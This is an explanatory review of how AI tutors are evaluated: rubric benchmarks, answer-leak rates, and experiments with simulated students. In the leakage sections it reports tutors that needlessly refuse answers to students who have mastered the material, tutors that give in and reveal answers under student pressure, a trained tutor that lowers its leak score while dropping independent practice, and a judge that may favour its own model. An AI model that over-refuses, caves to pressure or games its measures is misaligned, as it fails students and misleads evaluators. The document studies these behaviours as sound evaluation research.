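Three of the four companies made little or no progress, and Google's newer model scored lower than its older one. General improvements in language models may not improve tutoring much, or the remaining points may depend on what each expert happened to want. A tutor that hasn't seen the rubric has to guess, for example, that a reply should include an analogy. Models met only 37% of the criteria that asked for alternative solutions, examples or analogies, compared with 53% of those about identifying the student's right and wrong steps.

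Muse Spark scores 12 points higher than the next model, so there was room to improve. The leaderboard doesn't show whether Muse Spark is a much better tutor or writes the kind of thorough reply that meets many criteria at once. Teachers could help settle this by comparing its replies with GPT-5.4 Pro's without knowing which model wrote which.

*DeepTutor* introduced a different benchmark, also called TutorBench. It uses interactive tasks and gives each simulated learner a detailed profile of what they know, based on university textbooks and research papers. Scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

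MMTutorBench, the handwritten-mathematics benchmark by Yang and colleagues, contains 770 key steps from teaching videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.69 points out of 6, while human experts averaged 5.85 on a subset of the problems. In a multi-turn test, GPT-5 became better at identifying the idea the student needed but worse at keeping to the current step, which it did only 9% of the time by the third turn.

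### Students who won't cooperate

Most of these benchmarks assume a student who is willing to work. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), from researchers at KAIST in South Korea and several partners, covers students who refuse, withdraw, lose focus or get upset. It is based on 300 published case studies, mostly from North America and Europe. Language models extracted what each student did, what the teacher tried and whether it worked. The models then wrote 923 dialogues of six turns, each ending with the student's difficult behaviour, and turned the strategies that worked into scoring criteria. An AI tutor's reply succeeds if it meets at least one criterion.

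Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate at 55.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 54.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52.2%. All 11 models were better at the next reply than at planning support over several weeks. Opus, for example, succeeded in 67.0% of cases on the first task and 43.3% on the second. When Opus only had to pick the documented strategy from four options, it was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

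In one of the cases that every model failed, a student refuses to present her work because she thinks it is wrong, and calls herself stupid. The strategy from the case study is to check with her that the work is accurate before she presents it. The models instead responded that mistakes are acceptable, which is kind but leaves her believing she made some.

A reply fails this benchmark if it matches nothing in the case study's list of successes, so some failed replies might still have worked. One of the people who checked the dialogues against the case studies said that the lines felt "more like separate monologues than a natural conversation".

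*TutorCaseBench* also tests whether the length of the dialogue history affects the results. For a quarter of the student profiles, the researchers had the dialogues rewritten with four and with eight turns. The average success rate was 45.8% with four turns, 46.6% with six and 46.8% with eight. The models' rankings hardly changed either, with rank correlations of 0.916 between four and six turns and 0.911 between six and eight.

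MathTutorBench seems to show the opposite, since most models' win rates fell in longer dialogues. But its longer dialogues are different conversations from its shorter ones, so they may be harder for other reasons. The win rate also depends on the human teacher's reply, and teachers may reply better once they know the student. TutorCaseBench is a better test of the effect of length because it keeps the student and the rubric the same. It covers only a small range of lengths, though, and eight turns is still very short for a lesson.

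### Right, wrong and roundabout

Suppose the fractions student writes 6/12 + 4/12 = 10/12. This is correct, though sixths would have been quicker. A tutor who marks it wrong discourages sound reasoning, and one who just says "perfect" misses a chance to show her the shorter route. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, tested whether language models can recognise valid but inefficient steps like this one. They used propositional logic because a computer can list every valid step in a proof, so they didn't need human raters to judge correctness.

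The dataset contains 516 unfinished proofs from a tutoring system used on a US university course. The smallest number of steps left to the conclusion was calculated for each proof. A step is optimal if it is valid and reduces that number by one. It is a valid alternative if it follows from the rules but brings the conclusion no closer, and incorrect if no rule allows it. For example, if the task is to prove D from A, "if A then C" and "if C then D", deriving C is optimal. Rewriting "if C then D" as "if not D then not C" is a valid alternative.

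Seven models played the student and wrote a next step for each of 516 proofs. They also played the tutor in three versions, which differed in how much of the expert's solution the tutor was given. This produced 10,836 pairs of step and feedback (516 × 7 × 3). The tutors labelled optimal steps almost perfectly, with F1 scores from 0.94 to 0.99, but their scores ranged from 0 to 0.76 for valid alternatives and from 0.04 to 0.55 for incorrect steps.

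The models made different kinds of errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 71% of the incorrect steps as valid, while Llama 3 rejected 91% of the valid alternatives, though that figure comes from fewer than 50 cases. GPT-4.1 made both errors, rejecting 39% of valid alternatives and accepting 29% of incorrect steps. Showing the tutor more of the expert's solution made almost no difference.

Every version of the tutor was given the expert's next step, so recognising an optimal step took little more than comparing the two. This makes the high scores on optimal steps less impressive. The number of pairs also implies that each model marked only the steps it had written itself. A model will probably accept its own argument for a wrong step, so these results may exaggerate how often it would accept a real student's error. All seven models are now old.

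Feedback was not always useful, even when the label was correct. Two annotators scored a sample of the feedback, and it scored lowest on identifying the specific error and on telling the student what to do next.

### How the benchmarks compare

| Benchmark | Source of dialogues | Subject | Unit scored | Scorer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathTutorBench | Human teachers with simulated students; real lessons by novices | School mathematics | One reply, plus separate skills | Reward model; answer keys | Solving ability doesn't predict the scaffolding score |
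| TutorBench | Written by subject experts | Six STEM subjects | One reply | LLM judge, with a rubric for each prompt | Best score 55.7% at launch, 68.6% on the latest leaderboard |
| MMTutorBench | Teaching videos, with student questions added | Handwritten mathematics | Mostly one reply | LLM judge, with a rubric for each problem | Best model 4.69 out of 6, human experts 5.85 |
| KMP-Bench | Written by language models; people checked the plans | Mathematics, kindergarten to grade 8 | One reply, plus separate skills | LLM judge, against a reference reply | Best win rate 73.1% |
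| *TutorCaseBench* | Written by language models from case studies | Difficult behaviour, any subject | One reply or one support plan | LLM judge, with a rubric for each student | Best model succeeds in 55.8% of cases |
| Yasir and colleagues | Real unfinished proofs; steps written by language models | Propositional logic | One label and one piece of feedback | Computed list of valid steps; two annotators | Models misjudge valid alternatives and incorrect steps |

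As of October 2026, none of the six benchmarks has a published score for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the table's sources are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in *TutorCaseBench*. Buyers therefore have to extrapolate from earlier models to estimate how well a current one tutors. This is unsafe because scores can rise or fall between versions. On TutorBench, Gemini's score fell, while Meta's rose by 28 points.

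### What a fixed history cannot test

Suppose reply B gets full marks on one of these benchmarks. The student might then answer "smaller, so I must have gone wrong", "larger, because 5 is more than 2", or "idk". Each answer calls for a different response, but the benchmark doesn't test how the tutor would respond. A tutor that would take her answer into account gets the same score as one that would ignore it and give the next hint. This matters most when the tutor's reply is a question, because much of a question's value lies in what the tutor learns from the answer.

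The conversation before the cut also comes from a different tutor. A model that would have started with a number line has to continue the other tutor's lesson instead, including any confusion that tutor caused. If the model's own hint is misleading, the item ends before the student acts on it, so the model never has to deal with the confusion it causes.

Failures that are rare in single replies can be common in whole lessons. If 5% of a tutor's replies contain a misleading statement and these errors are independent, about 64% of 20-reply lessons will contain at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Errors in a real lesson are probably not independent, since one misunderstanding can affect several replies. Fewer lessons would then contain errors, but those lessons would contain more of them. Scoring replies separately can't show how errors are spread across lessons.

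With a fixed history, researchers can test whether a tutor uses what it knows about the student. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, took 75 situations from a tutoring system and removed pieces of the context, such as the student's errors, to see how the models' replies changed. If a tutor gives the same hint with and without the student's error, it isn't adapting to that error. The same check would work on any of the benchmarks above, but it can't show whether adapting helped, because a reply can change with the error and still be wrong for the student.

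Adak and colleagues argue more generally that showing a tutor has some component, such as a diagnosis of the student's error, doesn't show that the component works or that it improves what comes afterwards. They want researchers to test the links between stages. These benchmarks test the link from the student's mistake to the tutor's reply fairly well, but testing the link from the reply to the student's next attempt requires a student who can respond.

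## Measuring whether the tutor gives away the answer

Many comparisons of AI tutors include a leak rate, which measures how often the tutor gives away the answer. Leaks seem simpler to assess than the quality of hints, which raters disagree about. They also plausibly affect learning, since a student who has read the solution no longer needs to find it. In a trial in Turkish high schools, students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam. Leak rates are still difficult to measure, however, and a tutor can achieve a very low one without teaching anything.

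### What counts as a leak

*AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (2024) counts the answer as revealed only if the tutor states the final answer before the student does and the student then gets it right. For the sum 1/2 + 1/3, this definition covers "It's 5/6", with or without an explanation, but not "Now work out 3/6 + 2/6", even though that hint does the hard part by choosing sixths and leaves the student only an easy addition.

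*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) defines leakage more broadly, to include both decisive calculations and hints so narrow that the student no longer works out the key step.

Confirming a student's answer is harder to classify. When a student asks whether 5/6 is right, "yes" is ordinary feedback if she worked it out, but it gives her the answer if she is guessing. A tutor that responds "too big" or "too small" to every guess will lead her to the answer without ever stating it.

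The table shows how two simple automatic checks would handle each kind of leak in the fractions example:

| Kind of leak | Example | Search for "5/6" | Symbolic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | "It's 5/6." | Finds it | Finds it |
| Full worked solution | "Use sixths: 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6." | Finds it | Finds it |
| Decisive step | "Now work out 3/6 + 2/6." | Misses it | Finds it |
| Confirmation | "Yes", after the student guesses 5/6 | Misses it | Misses it |

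### Finding leaks in a transcript

Searching the tutor's text for the answer takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a search for 5/6 misses "five sixths" and 10/12. It also raises false alarms. If the answer is 4, the search flags "look at step 4". It also flags a tutor who repeats an answer the student has already given, unless the program checks who wrote it first.

A program that compares values instead of characters recognises 10/12 and 3/6 + 2/6, since both equal 5/6. But 1/2 + 1/3 also equals 5/6, so the program flags a tutor who only repeats the question. It needs a list of expressions to ignore, and it still can't interpret a "yes".

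An LLM judge can assess the meaning of a tutor's reply. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) searches replies for the digits of the answer and passes any matches to such a judge. The judge can dismiss false alarms, but the method misses leaks that don't contain those digits. The judge's agreement with two human annotators on tutors' replies averaged 0.81 (Cohen's kappa). However, this was measured on only 30 examples, and the researchers had reworded the judge's prompt until agreement was high.

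In a preprint, Kadir revised a set of text rules until they caught every leak in one collection of 200 test cases, but the rules caught none in a fresh collection with disguised answers. An LLM judge caught 83% of the leaks in the fresh collection. In a different test, Kadir had three versions of Gemini judge the same 480 exchanges, in which a student was trying to get the answer out of a tutor. One found leaks in 275 of them, another in 41 and the third in 16.

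People can use their knowledge of teaching to decide whether a hint gives away too much, but they don't always agree. Agreement among Kadir's three human raters was only 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha. On the exchanges they rated, the majority vote of the three Gemini models found about a tenth of the leaks that a majority of the people saw. This comparison was small and exploratory, but it is a reason not to assume that a judge's leak count accurately measures how often a tutor gives away the answer.

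### Leaks per turn and per dialogue

Suppose a tutor writes 500 replies in 100 dialogues. There are 25 replies that leak the answer, and they fall in 20 different dialogues. Then

leakage per turn = 25/500 = 5%

leakage per dialogue = 20/100 = 20%

The rate per dialogue and the rate per turn are both correct, but a developer advertising the tutor will probably prefer the lower one. The rate per dialogue is closer to what matters to a student, because one leak is enough to end her search for the answer. But it rises with the length of the dialogues, because every extra reply is another chance to leak, so a tutor that works through problems slowly can look worse than one that moves quickly. In contrast, a tutor can halve its rate per turn by splitting every message in two. Reporting both rates with the average dialogue length avoids most of the confusion.

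A benchmark that scores single replies can miss that a tutor gives away the answer. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model, on both single replies and full dialogues. A reward model scored its reply higher than the human teacher's in 60% of conversations cut off midway. But when the same model tutored a simulated student from start to finish on another set of problems, it gave away the solution in 93% of dialogues.

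Leakage also changes the meaning of a success rate. Suppose 70 of the 100 students finish with the right answer, but 18 of them do so only after a leak. *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* calls the difference adjusted success. With S for the success rate and T for the share who succeeded after the tutor told them the answer,

adjusted success = S − T = 70% − 18% = 52%

So 52 students solved the problem without being told the answer. The leaks may have helped the other 18, but those students might also have solved it without them. A tutor is more likely to give away the answer when a student is struggling, so these 18 may have been weaker to begin with.

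The same paper combines the two rates in a tutoring score, their harmonic mean:

tutoring score = 2S(S − T) / (2S − T)

The score here is about 60%. A tutor that never gave away the answer and had the same 52 students succeed would score 52%, so the formula gives partial credit for the 18 students who were told the answer. Whether the tutor deserves that credit depends on what those students learned from being told, which neither rate measures.

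### The trade-off with solving the problem

A tutor that withholds more may leave more students stuck. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured both effects on 500 mathematics problems. The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model that could solve each problem by itself no more than 60% of the time. After the conversation it tried the same problem again several times, and the rise in its solve rate was

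Δ solve rate = share correct after the conversation − share correct before

A separate LLM judge decided whether the tutor had given away the solution at any point. The researchers also trained their own tutors by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the student's success and subtracted an adjustable penalty if a judge rejected the conversation because the tutor gave away the solution or was unhelpful.

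| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leak (%) | Rise that leaks can't explain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5 | – |
| Trained, penalty 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 | at least 5.8 |
| Trained, penalty 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 | at least 14.0 |
| Trained, penalty 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 | at least 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6 | – |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2 | – |
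| SocraticLM | 15.9 | 40.4 | – |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9 | at least 3.4 |

Among the trained tutors, a penalty of 0.5 reduced leakage by 64 points and the solve rate by about 5. Raising the penalty from 1.25 to 1.5 reduced leakage by only 10 more points and the solve rate by another 8. A penalty of 1.0 produced more leakage and a smaller rise in solve rate than 1.25 did, so some of the differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

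The last column is the average rise in solve rate minus the percentage of conversations with leaks. A leak can raise the solve rate on one problem by at most 100 points, so leaks in 5.4% of conversations can account for at most 5.4 points of the average rise. If the judge's labels are right, the tutor with the highest penalty therefore produced a rise of at least 15.8 points without leaking, the highest such minimum in the table. For GPT-4o and the other tutors with a dash, leaks could explain the whole rise.

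LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked the answer least, and a reward model rated its pedagogical quality highest, but its student barely improved. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may be too strict about withholding answers for students who need more direct guidance.

Part of this trade-off comes from the test itself. The student retried the same problem with the conversation still in view, so it could copy a leaked answer and get credit for it. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, the student instead had to solve a variant of the problem and could see only its own messages from the conversation. The gain was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

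gain = (share correct after − share correct before) / (1 − share correct before)

If the student gets worse, the study uses the plain difference. On this test, leaking made little difference to students' gains. Macina and colleagues trained one version of a small tutor with a rule against handing over the solution and another without it. The version with the rule leaked in 31% of dialogues and produced a gain of 0.25, while the version without it leaked in 61% and produced a gain of 0.23. Two other tutors that leaked in 83% and 93% of dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while the gains from competent tutors ranged only from 0.19 to 0.29.

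So telling looks useful when the simulated student can copy the answer and almost irrelevant when it can't. Neither result shows how telling affects a human student. A tutor also doesn't always have to choose between student success and less telling, because one that starts out doing badly on both has room to improve both. *AI-Powered Math Tutoring* (2025) compared a basic prompt with one that emphasised guiding questions, and the second prompt led to more success and much less telling in simulated dialogues with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

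Leak rates from different studies aren't comparable either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked the answer in 93% of dialogues in the study by Macina and colleagues, but in only 29% in the one by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. The two studies used different judges and set-ups, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues counted it as a leak if the tutor left the student only trivial work.

### Students who press for the answer

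The simulated students discussed so far mostly cooperated, but real students sometimes keep asking for the answer. Adak and colleagues treat leakage under this pressure as a separate problem from leakage through ordinary helpfulness, and say that researchers have to test for it directly.

*SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ACL conference, tests whether a tutor gives away the answer using 9,087 pairs of a student and a linear algebra question. Each "student" is a list of mastered concepts. The researchers mapped which of 211 concepts depend on which others, and worked out which ones each question requires. If the student lacks any required concept, the tutor should withhold the solution and ask about a missing concept. If the student has mastered them all, the tutor may answer, so the same reply can count as giving away the answer for one student but be appropriate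 for another.

The table gives results for six of the 14 models, rounded to whole percentages. The pressure column gives the worse result from two ways of pressing for a solution.

| Tutor | Withholds when a concept is missing | Withholds under pressure | Answers when the student has mastered everything (no pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91 | 74 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94 | 24 | 99 |
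| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 4 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 66 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100 | 12 | 18 |
| Qwen3-80B | 99 | 0 | 1 |

All six models look excellent in the first column, where students applied no pressure, but most gave away the answer under pressure. A leak rate measured with polite students is therefore a poor guide to how a tutor will behave when students push for the answer the night before homework is due. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

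The last column shows that Qwen3-80B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed in a different way. They withheld the solution from nearly every student who needed teaching, but also from most students who had nothing left to learn from the question. An ordinary leak rate would rank them at the top.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether a tutor that withheld the solution went on to teach. Under the more effective kind of pressure, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld it in 66% of cases, but only 46% of those replies addressed a missing concept. It did both in about 31% of cases (0.66 × 0.46), compared with about 66% for GPT-5. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because the evaluation used a GPT-5 agent alongside manual checks.

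### Low leakage without good teaching

A tutor can have a low leak rate without helping the student. Reply C, "Nice try, keep going!", has a leak rate of zero, as would a refusal or silence. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, one untrained model had a leak rate of only 17%, but 70% of its turns had reached the student empty.

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training tutors in which a dialogue gets no reward for any quality, including leakage control, if the tutor leaves the tutoring unfinished. A tutor therefore can't get reward for avoiding leaks by staying silent or refusing outright to help. The rule doesn't prevent a tutor from finishing the lesson but making the student spend twenty minutes searching pointlessly.

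Adak and colleagues warn that once a measure becomes a training target, a tutor can improve its score without improving learning. *The Assistance Dilemma* reports a possible example. The largest trained tutor supplied answers in 2.2% of its teaching moves, compared with 15.5% for the model it started from, and it asked for justifications more than twice as often. But it stopped setting independent work entirely. Macina and colleagues attribute this to training on one problem at a time, which is too short for gradually reducing help to show a benefit. A leak rate can't detect this loss, because a tutor that never has students work alone may also never tell them an answer.

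Good human teachers sometimes reveal most of the answer. In *MathDial* (2023), teachers judged that they had resolved the student's confusion in almost 89% of their conversations. They did this mainly with scaffolding questions in about 75% of conversations, and by revealing most of the answer in about 14%. These are the teachers' own assessments, and the students were simulated, but a benchmark that penalises every revelation would mark down a move that these teachers sometimes found necessary.

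Research on beginners gives a stronger reason to tolerate a tutor that sometimes gives the answer. Novices often learn more from studying worked examples, which are problems presented with their full solutions, than from spending the same time on problems they can't yet solve. Cognitive load theory attributes this to the limits of working memory. A student who is searching for a way forward has little attention left for the method, and a worked example removes the search. Reading a method she already knows takes time away from practising it, so the benefit fades as she learns and can reverse, which is a case of the expertise reversal effect.

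One reason to let beginners struggle first is that, as Macina and colleagues point out, withholding information makes students generate their own solutions and draw on what they already know. But this is mainly an argument about when to explain, and a teacher who accepts it can still show the whole solution after the student has made a serious attempt.

A worked example also needn't give away the answer to the student's problem. The tutor can work through 1/4 + 1/5 = 5/20 + 4/20 = 9/20 and then ask the student to try 1/2 + 1/3. She sees the whole method but still has to find the answer, 5/6, herself. A sensible measure should not count this as leakage unless the tutor goes on to solve 1/2 + 1/3 too.

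### Scoring leakage against what the student can do

The same response can help one student and deprive another of practice, so whether a leak counts against the tutor should depend on what the student can already do. SHAPE is a large step toward this, but its rule is in some tension with the research on worked examples. It allows solutions for students who have mastered everything and forbids them for students who lack a concept, even though those students often have the most to gain from seeing a solution.

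The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider what the student is supposed to be practising. Suppose the fractions sum is one line in a probability problem, and the student has added fractions correctly for years. Telling her 5/6 doesn't deprive her of practice she needs, and it saves time for the part she is there to learn. Zhao and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they defend direct answers. If she has never met a common denominator, telling her can also be useful, as long as she gets another sum to do afterwards. Telling her does the most damage between these two cases, when she could have found the answer herself with a question like the one in reply B. This middle case is roughly Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, and SHAPE can't identify it because it treats each concept as either mastered or not.

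An evaluator could get closer with a short dynamic assessment beforehand, using a similar problem and a single hint. Students who need the hint are the ones for whom a revealed answer should count as a leak. For students who are stuck even with the hint, the evaluator should look for the opposite error, continuing to withhold:

leak rate = (students told the answer who could have found it with a hint) / (all students who could have found it with a hint)

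over-withholding rate = (students refused a solution who were stuck even with a hint) / (all students who were stuck even with a hint)

A tutor that refuses everyone scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, so it no longer looks like a good tutor. This requires an extra test for each student and each skill. The result also goes out of date as the student learns, so a long lesson would need more than one test.

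## Simulated students

Many of the leak rates above come from lessons with a simulated student, a language model that researchers instruct or train to behave like a learner. Unlike the fixed history in a benchmark, a simulated student responds to the tutor, so the tutor can send reply B, read the response and continue the lesson. Adak and colleagues found simulated students in 14 of the 88 studies they coded.

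In *Applications of Simulated Students* (1994), Kurt VanLehn, Stellan Ohlsson and Rod Nason proposed that teachers could practise on simulated students, learners could work alongside them, and developers could try out lessons on them before using the lessons with real students. At that time, researchers had to program what a simulated student knew and how it learned. A language model can supply the student's side of a conversation with almost no work from researchers, but nobody has specified how that simulated student learns.

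Researchers can give every tutor a simulated student who starts from the same mistake, whereas a real student would bring what she learned from one tutor to the next. They can also run each lesson fifty times to average out chance. No child loses lesson time to a bad tutor, which matters most when researchers suspect that a tutor does harm.

### Five ways to build one

The simplest method is a persona, a prompt that describes the student's age, subject and manner. The model then plays the student in fluent conversation. *CONVOLEARN* (Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam, 2026) had certified teachers tutor a persona called Jamie, played by Gemini 1.5 Pro, in middle-school earth science. Of the 323 teachers who finished, 60.7% rated Jamie's realism 4 or 5 out of 5. The teachers struggled to connect the lesson to Jamie's culture because they knew nothing about Jamie's background. A persona also doesn't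 specify what the student can't do, so the model tends to use its own knowledge, which goes far beyond a twelve-year-old's.

A researcher can add a misconception to the prompt, such as "you add the top numbers and then the bottom numbers". The student will then write 2/5, and 2/9 for 1/4 + 1/5. But the prompt doesn't cover other questions, such as whether 2/5 is larger or smaller than 1/2, which the tutor asks in reply B. The model can compare the two fractions easily, so it may answer "smaller, so I must have gone wrong", which makes reply B look like excellent teaching for every student. Or it may follow the prompt too closely and write 2/5 whatever the tutor does, so no tutor can succeed.

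Another approach is to write down the student's knowledge skill by skill. SHAPE's lists of mastered concepts are a simple version. A more detailed one borrows from Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s for estimating what students know, and gives each skill a probability p that the student has mastered it. Then

chance of a right answer = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g

p after practice = p + (1 − p)t

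where s is the chance of a slip, g is the chance of a lucky guess, and t is the chance of learning the skill in one round of practice. With p = 0.3, s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.2, the student starts with a 41% chance of adding two fractions correctly, and one round of practice raises it to 51%. A program decides whether she gets the sum right, and the language model only puts the result into words, so it has less opportunity to show off what it knows.

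But the researcher has to choose t. If t is the same for every kind of help, all tutors teach equally well in the simulation. If t is higher for questions than for explanations, the tutor that asks questions does better because the researcher assumed that questions teach more.

Researchers can instead fine-tune a model on what real students typed, which requires a lot of transcripts. The model's replies are short and informal, like those of real students, but it tends to behave like the average student in the data. It may also be unreliable when a tutor does something that the tutors in the transcripts never did.

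In the last method, the researcher gives the problem to a model that often can't solve it, such as the small Llama model in the leakage experiments by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. Its mistakes are real rather than role-played, and it can't reveal an answer it doesn't have. But they are a language model's mistakes, and a model that fails a doctoral chemistry question may add fractions perfectly. The simulated student's parameters also stay the same throughout the lesson, so any improvement disappears when the researcher removes the transcript.

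### Simulated students as a source of dialogues

Many studies use a simulated student only to keep the conversation going, and score the tutor's behaviour. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) uses the student to create situations that test a tutor. At each turn of a lesson on a school word problem, a program picks one of nine student actions with equal probability, and a language model acts it out. The student might get stuck, give an ambiguous answer, change the subject or solve the problem. Each action determines which of twelve rules apply, such as not revealing the next step, and an LLM judge decides whether the tutor's reply follows each of those rules. Because all nine actions are equally likely, rare events, such as a distracted student, come up often enough to measure.

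To check the judge, the researchers generated 500 dialogues in which the tutor followed the rules in half of its replies and broke them in the other half. The judge gave the intended verdict in 2,655 of 3,145 cases, or 84.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.69. The judge was right only 77% of the time about whether the tutor had revealed information, and 72% about whether it had adapted its explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the student, the tutor and the judge in these dialogues, so the judge may be less accurate with other companies' tutors.

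Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came first among the tutors. With a prompt that listed all twelve rules, it followed the applicable ones 82% of the time, compared with 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same two tutors, the scores were 84.3% and 79.0%. Mussabayev and colleagues say this preserves the original gap of five points, but the gap in their main results is nine, so Claude may have favoured its own tutoring a little. Every tutor was bad at asking students to clarify an ambiguous answer, and even Claude asked only 47% of the time.

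Equal sampling makes the overall score hard to interpret, because real lessons don't contain equal numbers of the nine actions. Much of Claude's lead comes from moments when the student has solved the problem, where Claude followed 70% of the rules and Gemini followed 30%. In a hypothetical lesson with 40% wrong attempts, 30% correct attempts, 15% questions about a specific point, 10% moments when the student is stuck and 5% solved problems, the same results would put Gemini ahead, 84% to 82%. The researchers acknowledge that the student's abrupt changes of behaviour fragment the conversations, and that they haven't shown that the lessons resemble real ones.

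*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the student constant to find out whether tutors teach differently when told that the student is, for example, an immigrant. In the main test, the same Llama-3.1-8B model plays every student from the same kind of prompt, which gives only the student's grade, subject and general behaviour. Only the tutor's prompt changes. It may describe "a Grade 9 female student", or give the student's immigration background, first language or family income. The student model isn't told about this demographic background, so a consistent difference between two versions of a lesson should come from the tutor.

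An LLM judge scores each reply on points such as recognising mistakes and withholding the answer. For each question, the researchers take the difference in score between two groups and rank these differences by size. The measure of bias is

r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

where W⁺ is the sum of the ranks that favour one group and W⁻ is the sum of those that favour the other. It is zero when the two balance, and the researchers treat anything beyond 0.10 in either direction as meaningful. The largest average was 0.28, for DeepSeek-R1-70B in physics when its prompt gave the student's first language. Gaps for gender and income were generally smaller than those for language and immigration.

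These averages ignore the sign of r, so chance alone pushes them above zero. If a comparison uses 100 pairs of lessons whose scores differ, an unbiased tutor would have an average absolute r of about 0.09. The gap of 0.28 is well above that, but many of the others are close to it.

In a further test, the researchers also gave the student a gender, which sometimes conflicted with the one in the tutor's prompt. The gender gap was larger in 11 of 15 comparisons when the two prompts conflicted, though some of the difference may come from the student. The benchmark measures unequal treatment but can't show unequal learning. For example, a child who is new to English might misread a hint that gives the fixed student no trouble. But one reason the researchers give for using a simulation is that the same experiment with real children would deliberately expose some of them to worse teaching.

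### Measuring the simulated student's gain

Researchers can also test the simulated student before and after the lesson and credit the tutor with the improvement, as in the leakage experiments. They can report the plain gain or the normalised gain, which is the plain gain divided by the largest gain the student could have made. Normalising helps when students start at different levels. For example, a student who goes from 0.40 to 0.55 and one who goes from 0.80 to 0.95 both gain 0.15, but their normalised gains are 0.25 (0.15/0.60) and 0.75 (0.15/0.20).

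Shi, Liang and Xu (2025), in *EducationQ*, measured the gain from 14 tutors on 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects, from undergraduate to doctoral level. The student was Llama 3.1 70B. It answered each question, discussed it with the tutor for five rounds and then answered it again. The tutor saw the question, the student's reasoning and whether the answer was right, but not the answer options. A separate evaluator model compared the teaching in some of the dialogues. The student started at 47.7% correct with every tutor, so the two kinds of gain give the same ranking:

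| Tutor | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 0.12 |
| o1-mini | 5.8 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.4 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 0.09 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 4.1 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Nemo | 3.9 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.8 | 0.07 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 3.7 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 3.3 | 0.06 |
| Command R | 2.9 | 0.06 |
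| GPT-4o mini | 2.4 | 0.05 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 0.02 |

All of these models date from 2024, so the table is mainly useful for seeing how the method behaves. Llama 3.1 70B taught better than the Llama 3.1 model almost six times its size. With the 70B model's help, the student corrected 200 wrong answers and changed 36 right answers to wrong ones. Those counts give a standard error of about one point for the gain, so the model's first place looks safe, but tutors half a point apart could easily swap places on another set of questions.

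The winner was also the model that played the student, which raises the suspicion that it did well because it was talking to itself. The researchers checked by trying three students with three tutors on the 198 questions that came from a set called GPQA Diamond. The table gives the gains in points:

| Student | Llama 3.1 70B as tutor | Qwen 2.5 72B as tutor | Mistral Nemo as tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
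| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The tutors rank in the same order for every student, so Llama's lead over these two tutors doesn't come only from tutoring a copy of itself. But the size of the gains depends heavily on the student. Mistral Nemo had the lowest starting score, 35%, and so the most room to improve, yet it gained the least from every tutor. An evaluator using only that student would have concluded that two of the three tutors hardly teach at all.

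The gain may not come from teaching. The tutor can reveal whether the student's first answer was right. If it sounds doubtful only after wrong answers, the student can just pick another option. GPQA questions have four options, and the student got 53% of them wrong at first. If it guessed among the other three every time the tutor sounded doubtful, it would gain almost 18 points on average, more than it did with the best tutor. A good control would be a tutor whose only response is "are you sure?" after every wrong answer.

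Some evidence suggests that the gains reflect more than this. Eight reviewers, seven of them educators, read 50 pairs of dialogues without knowing which model was teaching. On average, they gave 7.4 out of 10 to the tutors that had produced a gain and 6.4 to the others. None of the reviewers saw a tutor reveal an answer.

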